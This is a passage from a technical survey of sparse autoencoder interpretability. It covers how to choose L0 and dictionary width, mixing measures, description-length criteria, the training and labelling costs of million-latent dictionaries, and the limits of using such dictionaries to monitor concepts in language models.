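In the same experiments, a very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a small dictionary did. This may not contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because the method could miss much of the damage from a low L0. It detects features that old latents stop encoding when new ones are added. If a feature already has a latent that fires too rarely, adding others at the same L0 would not necessarily undo the mixing.

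Matryoshka training also causes hedging, because its smallest nested dictionaries have too few latents by design. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the smaller dictionaries in the loss, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting autoencoders detected known properties better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders, and absorption stayed low. But higher weights worked better in a test of removing unwanted associations, and the researchers do not know why.

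### Looking for the true L0 of a language model

Mixing should make latents more similar to one another. If two latents for perpendicular features both include a third feature at a weight of 0.2, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.04. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the average absolute cosine over all pairs of directions as a measure of mixing:

c_dec = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ |cos(w_i, w_j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

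In the 50-feature dataset, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11. This was still roughly true when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, so that even the true directions overlapped.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where c_dec jumped.

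More than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a known property from a few latents, were used to check whether this L0 was useful. Performance peaked near the elbow in both models. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

Most public autoencoders have a lower L0. Many of those that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, and Google recommends 30 to 60 for Gemma Scope 2. If the result holds generally, most of the latents that researchers have studied are mixtures.

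The agreement between c_dec and probing is fairly good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these models, but weaker evidence that 200 is correct. An elbow marks a value less precisely than a minimum does, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one. They think the case for using c_dec is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no probing tasks.

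Probing is a reasonable test. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of several tests in which the most reliable was a probing benchmark of 113 datasets, apparently the same one. But probing doesn't measure whether the language model uses a property, and the best number of active latents on the other tests described earlier ranges from about 25 to more than 400.

The elbow might also reflect how many latents an autoencoder can identify rather than how many features are present. With 32,768 latents (N) and 200 active (k), k × ln(N/k) is about 1,020. In the simulations described earlier, recovery needed about twice that many dimensions, or 2,040. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304. This may be a coincidence, but a limit on identification would also make probing peak near 200 if the true number of features were higher.

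### Too high for some latents and too low for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activation vectors project onto the latents' directions in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent that mixes many features should overlap at least slightly with most inputs, so its projections should spread widely around zero. The distribution was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200.

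At an L0 of 750, the centre was narrower still, but the distribution also had a large hump of strong positive projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so the L0 was too low for the first group and too high for the second.

BatchTopK makes this more likely because it applies one threshold to all latents. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on the probing tasks at high L0, as we would expect if this explanation is correct.

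The average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. If there is a correct answer, it consists of a frequency for each of the N latents, and infinitely many incorrect sets of frequencies have the same sum. A correct average L0 may therefore be necessary, but it is not sufficient. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, dictionaries with the right number of latents and the right average L0 still missed most of the features.

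### A true L0 without a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units. If so, it is unclear what a true L0 would count. A blue square has two features if the units are colours and shapes, but one if the units are colour-shape combinations, so a dictionary of the first kind would have a different correct L0 from a dictionary of the second.

An L0 may still be correct for a given dictionary size and dataset. *Sparse but Wrong* has some evidence for this in an appendix, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature dataset. They expected such a dictionary to do best by learning the 25 most common features, of which an average of 7.6 are present per input. The latents mixed features least near an L0 of 7.6, where c_dec was also lowest. But they still included parts of the 25 features that had no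 latent, so even the best L0 for a small dictionary doesn't eliminate mixing.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional data from 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, such as dog breeds under "dog". The true L0 is 34. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and report that an L0 of 25 seemed to be a good setting for most dictionary types.

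They don't say how many of the 4,096 most common features are present on an average input. The formula they used to generate the frequencies suggests about two-thirds of the total, or 23. This estimate is rough because the hierarchy changes the frequencies, but it is close to 25.

*SynthSAEBench* also shows that a good L0 does not ensure that latents detect their features accurately. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when those features were absent. The best F1 score at any L0 was about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activation vectors reached 0.97.

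The rarer the missing features are, the less the best L0 depends on N. Halving the toy dictionary lowered the best L0 from 11 to 7.6 because even the rarest toy features were fairly common. In real dictionaries, most latents are so rare that they add little to the L0, so an incomplete dictionary does not by itself rule out a fairly definite true L0.

The lack of indivisible units is a more serious problem. If a larger dictionary replaces separate features with combinations, the best L0 should fall as N grows. Real dictionaries seem to add both combinations and missing features. Finding the minimum of c_dec at several dictionary sizes for the same layer of a language model would test this directly. Nobody seems to have done this, and the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* do not include dictionaries with more latents than features.

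The measure c_dec scores a dictionary of separate parts as less mixed than a dictionary of combinations. With three colours and three shapes in perpendicular directions, it is 0 for the dictionary with six latents, one per colour or shape, and 0.25 for the dictionary with nine latents, one per combination. This ranking is right if the model's features are nearly perpendicular. But Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model gives similar features similar directions. In that case, a correct dictionary would have a high c_dec and appear to mix features.

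*Sparse but Wrong* also assumes that every feature is a single direction, as its authors acknowledge. For a circular feature, the number of active latents depends on how finely the dictionary covers the circle, so it has no true L0 independent of the dictionary.

The idea of a true L0 therefore seems most useful as a warning against very sparse dictionaries. It is plausible that there is a best L0 for a given model, layer, dictionary size and type of autoencoder, but the evidence comes mainly from artificial data and a few layers of two small language models.

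### Setting the L0 automatically

In the toy experiments, JumpReLU autoencoders reached the correct L0, staying close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights λ. This makes sense if the latents already match the features, because firing less often would then lose real features while firing more often would gain almost nothing. But an L0 that hardly responds to λ implies a knee in the frontier, and the frontiers from language models are smooth. The same method is therefore unlikely to settle on a particular L0 in language models.

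Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to minimise c_dec during training. Their procedure starts with a high L0, because going too low can do permanent damage, and adjusts it every 100 steps, pushing it slightly downwards where the curve is flat. This worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because c_dec is noisy, changes little near the best L0 and responds slowly to a new L0.

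Other methods choose the number of active latents separately for each token. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee and Davies, 2025) uses the length of the activation vector x. If the directions of the active latents are nearly perpendicular, their squared activations should add up to roughly the squared length of x, so the autoencoder activates latents until the sum reaches that value. It reconstructs x about as well as TopK does and has no k to tune. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the method has another setting that may affect the L0, and that the resulting L0 is much higher than most researchers consider practical.

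*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex each input is and gives complex inputs more active latents. This accounts for variation between tokens, but whoever trains the autoencoder still sets the minimum and maximum k, so the method does not determine how many latents should be active overall.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains a single autoencoder to reconstruct with any number of active latents up to 128, so the number can be chosen after training. At each L0 in that range, it does at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with a k of 32, 64 or 128. This is convenient if there is no correct L0. But if *Sparse but Wrong* is right, training with very few active latents could encourage the latents to mix features, and reconstruction error would not reveal it.

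*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing N and L0 together. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, it selects the one whose codes take the fewest bits. A lower L0 means fewer latents to list but usually requires a larger dictionary, so the best choice is an intermediate L0 and dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method can't select an L0 for a fixed N, because changing only the L0 also changes the error.

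## How long the explanation is, for one token and for the whole model

To learn what a language model represents at one token, a person can read the labels of the k active latents, though the reconstruction error stays unexplained. Learning everything the model represents at that layer requires reading all N labels, which is about 21,000 times as many when k = 50 and N = 1,048,576. A wider dictionary always has more labels in total, even if it needs fewer active latents per token.

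### Bits per token

The number of active latents is only a rough measure of the first length, because it ignores how many latents there were to choose from. Counting bits takes this into account. There are "N choose k" ways to pick k latents out of N, so naming one such set takes

log₂(N choose k) ≈ k × log₂(eN/k)

bits.

| N | k | Bits to name the active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 486 |
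| 1,048,576 | 50 | 786 |
| 1,048,576 | 30 | 492 |

The approximation gives 490 and 790 bits for the first two rows. Each doubling of the dictionary adds about one bit per active latent, so a dictionary 64 times as wide needs 6 more bits for each of the 50 active latents. The explanation stays the same length only if k falls to about 30.

The GPT-4 formula of Gao and colleagues suggests that k can fall much further than this. The two dictionaries have nearly equal error, but identifying which latents are active for a token takes 1,332 bits with 65,536 latents and 128 active, and 522 bits with 1,048,576 latents and 32 active.

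The comparison is valid only because the errors match. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, L0 hardly changed as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents. The description grew from about 373 to 549 bits per token, but it also became more accurate.

The count excludes the bits needed to record how strongly each latent fires. At 7 bits per activation, 50 latents need another 350 bits, and the wider dictionary in the table then matches the narrower one's total at a k of about 36 instead of 30.

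It also treats all latents as equally likely, which exaggerates the cost of a wide dictionary. A good code gives common latents short names and rare latents long ones. If latents fire independently, the average cost per token is the sum of the entropies H(p_i), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With the steeper of the two invented tails from earlier, p_i = 250/(i + 60)^1.5, this sum is about 350 bits for 16,384 latents and 410 bits for 1,048,576. These are lower than the 568 and 984 bits that equally likely latents would give, because the latents with long codes are rarely active.

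Finally, counting active latents measures an explanation's length only for a reader who already has the dictionary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures conciseness by the bits needed to describe the latents, but a person has to read their labels. Replacing separate latents for blue and square with one for blue squares leaves one fewer latent to list, though its label still has to mention both properties.

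### Choosing a dictionary by description length

*Interpretability as Compression*, by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, favors the sparse autoencoder whose explanation takes the fewest bits while keeping the error within a chosen tolerance. They base this rule on the idea of sending a language model's activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly.

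The size of the decoder is mostly ignored when measuring the length of an explanation, because it is fixed while the codes grow with the number of tokens. This is reasonable when a computer does the decoding. With d = 2,304 and 16 bits per weight, a decoder with 1,048,576 latents takes about 36 billion more bits than one with 65,536. If the wider dictionary saves 810 bits per token, as in the GPT-4 comparison, the savings make up for the larger decoder after about 45 million tokens.

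For a quick estimate, they use an upper bound of L0 × (B + log₂ N) bits per token, where B is the precision of each activation. They apply it to GPT-2 small with B = 7:

| How the activation vector is sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 1,405 |
| The 768 numbers themselves | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 where its formula adds them. After this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. Of the three, only the autoencoder loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

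To look for the best width, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and compared the autoencoders that had the same error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than text. If the GPT-4 formula is a guide, the best width for a large language model could be well above 65,536.

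The method also gives a rule for when a combination of features should have its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. The dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both.

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
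| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The three latents have a lower L0 penalty in both rows, but a shorter description length only in the second. The description lengths are equal when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

The first row has extra bits because the code describes each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because they think people should be able to understand each latent without checking the others. A dictionary of a million latents has about 550 billion pairs, far too many for anyone to study.

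Keeping a general latent, such as "animal", alongside a specific one, such as "bird", can shorten the description if the code includes the state of "bird" only when "animal" is active. The usual sparsity penalties discourage keeping both. The saving may be small, though. If animals appear on 10% of tokens and birds on 5%, this code takes an average of 0.569 bits per token, compared with 0.573 for separate latents for birds and other animals.

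The method's weak point is its error tolerance, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't pick an L0 at a fixed width. Adding the error to the information that must be sent doesn't seem to solve this. Bricken and colleagues looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information of autoencoder and data, but the total generally did not track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. An autoencoder with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could have a lower total than a sparser one.

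Someone has to choose the tolerance, and a stricter one may lead to a different width and L0. They also have to train many autoencoders to find several with the same error.

### Storing and training a million latents

A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, has

2 × 1,048,576 × 2,304 ≈ 4.83 billion

weights in its encoder and decoder. The language model itself has about 2.6 billion parameters. One such dictionary for the residual stream at each of its 26 layers would take about 126 billion weights, 48 times as many as the model.

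Even when the explanation of a token is short, the encoder has to score all N latents to determine which are active. The decoder then uses only the directions of those latents. For the million-latent dictionary, the scoring takes about 2.4 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as running Gemma 2 2B. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the inactive latents elsewhere in training, for a theoretical speed-up of up to six times. They found that the encoder then accounted for much of the remaining computation.

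Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent dictionaries on only three layers of Gemma 2 2B, training each dictionary on 16 billion tokens. Their full suite, which also covers larger Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind needed about 110 petabytes of storage for Gemma Scope 2, whose autoencoders have more than a trillion parameters in total.

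A single dictionary has become much cheaper to train. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B on one H100 GPU, with the language model on the same GPU. Training used 56.5 GiB of memory and took 0.78 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, training on 16 billion tokens would take about 35 days and cost about $2,500, assuming $3 per GPU-hour.

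The optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, and storing these in 8 bits doubled the width that fits on the GPU. Recomputing large intermediate results instead of storing them also doubled it.

The 8-bit averages barely changed the results on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But they made the reconstruction error 23 times as large on tokens at the start of a text, which have unusually large activation vectors and were left out of the training data. Rounding the averages up or down at random reduced this to about twice the full-precision error, with almost no extra overhead.

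The million-latent run lasted only 200 batches, so it shows that training at this width is possible but not whether the result is good. The post reports quality for dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents, and making the dictionary 16 times as wide did not noticeably improve the benchmark score. The extra latents may still be useful, since the benchmark may not test the rare concepts they represent.

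### Labelling a million latents

A person who spent five minutes on each latent would need about 42 working years to label a million. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore have language models write and test the labels. The cost depends mostly on how careful the labelling is:

| Method | Cost per latent | Cost of a million |
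|---|---|---|
| One explanation, 2024 prices | $0.00016 to $0.0034 | $160 to $3,400 |
| An agent that tests and revises explanations, 2026 | $0.006 to $0.13 | $6,000 to $130,000 |
| Careful judging of latents in a biology model, 2026 | $0.20 | $204,000 |

The first row gives July 2024 figures from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The listed price for testing explanations, $125 to $2,540 per million latents, is slightly lower than the price for writing them, but it appears to cover only a single prompt with five example texts per explanation. If so, the full test, which uses 70 texts, would cost about $1,750 to $36,000 per million latents, much more than writing the explanations.

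The agent in the second row comes from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). It proposes an explanation, tests it on new texts and revises it up to four times. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, the original explanation was the best for 17% of latents. If all five candidates were equally good, the original would be best 20% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that revising helps. With GPT-4o mini, the original was best 34% to 39% of the time, more often than any single revision.

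In the third row, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spent $28.76 on judging 141 latents and found 17 that were interpretable. Judging only latents that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries would have cost $2.94 and found 9 of the 17, but the extra training runs would probably have cost more than this saved. For a million latents, the savings could easily exceed the cost of the extra training. The filter would still miss about half of the interpretable latents, so it would serve poorly anyone who wants a complete list.

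A large AI company could afford any of these methods for one dictionary. Covering every layer, or a dictionary with a billion latents, would cost far more. A billion explanations would cost $160,000 at the lowest rate in the table and about $200 million at the highest.

### When the short explanation is enough

Most people who use a dictionary never need explanations for all of its latents. A 1,000-token conversation with an L0 of 50 involves at most 50,000 different latents at one layer, or 5% of a million-latent dictionary. Someone investigating that conversation can look up labels as needed, or pay to generate a label only when its latent fires. At EleutherAI's higher rate, 50,000 explanations cost about $170.

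This works well for questions about a given text. It also works for showing that a model represents something, since one well-tested latent may be enough.

Monitoring a model for a single concept is harder, because doing it reliably requires knowing all the latents that cover that concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. Someone monitoring only the first latent would miss these examples, though the second would be visible to anyone reading all the active latents at those tokens.

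Showing that a model lacks some behaviour is harder still. If a model behaves dangerously after a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, a person who reads the explanations for 10 million tokens has a 99% chance of never encountering the phrase. The best argument for labelling the full dictionary is that the list would include a latent for the phrase even if the phrase never came up. More generally, Bricken and colleagues say they see no way to search or enumerate a model's internal states without first decomposing them into parts that people can understand separately.

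But a full list helps only if it contains the right latent, and the results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that including it would take about a billion alive latents. The relevant information could also be in the reconstruction error, which has no labels. The usual labelling methods start from texts that activate the latent, so the labeller would need several examples of the phrase that is hard to find. Labelling a latent by the next tokens it promotes could avoid this problem, but may not reveal what activates it. Even if 99% of labels were correct, a million-latent dictionary would have about 10,000 wrong labels.

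Showing that something is absent from a model requires a complete dictionary, and no existing dictionary is complete enough. For now, the short explanations of single tokens are useful mainly for investigating particular texts and finding things that are present.

Research priorities have also moved away from complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

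Some researchers still hope to explain whole models, but without a separate dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that a language model's own neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons across all its layers, less than a quarter of the latents in a one-layer dictionary with a million latents. Explaining the neurons would also leave no reconstruction error. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the explanation of the whole model could be much shorter, and researchers would not have to choose its length.
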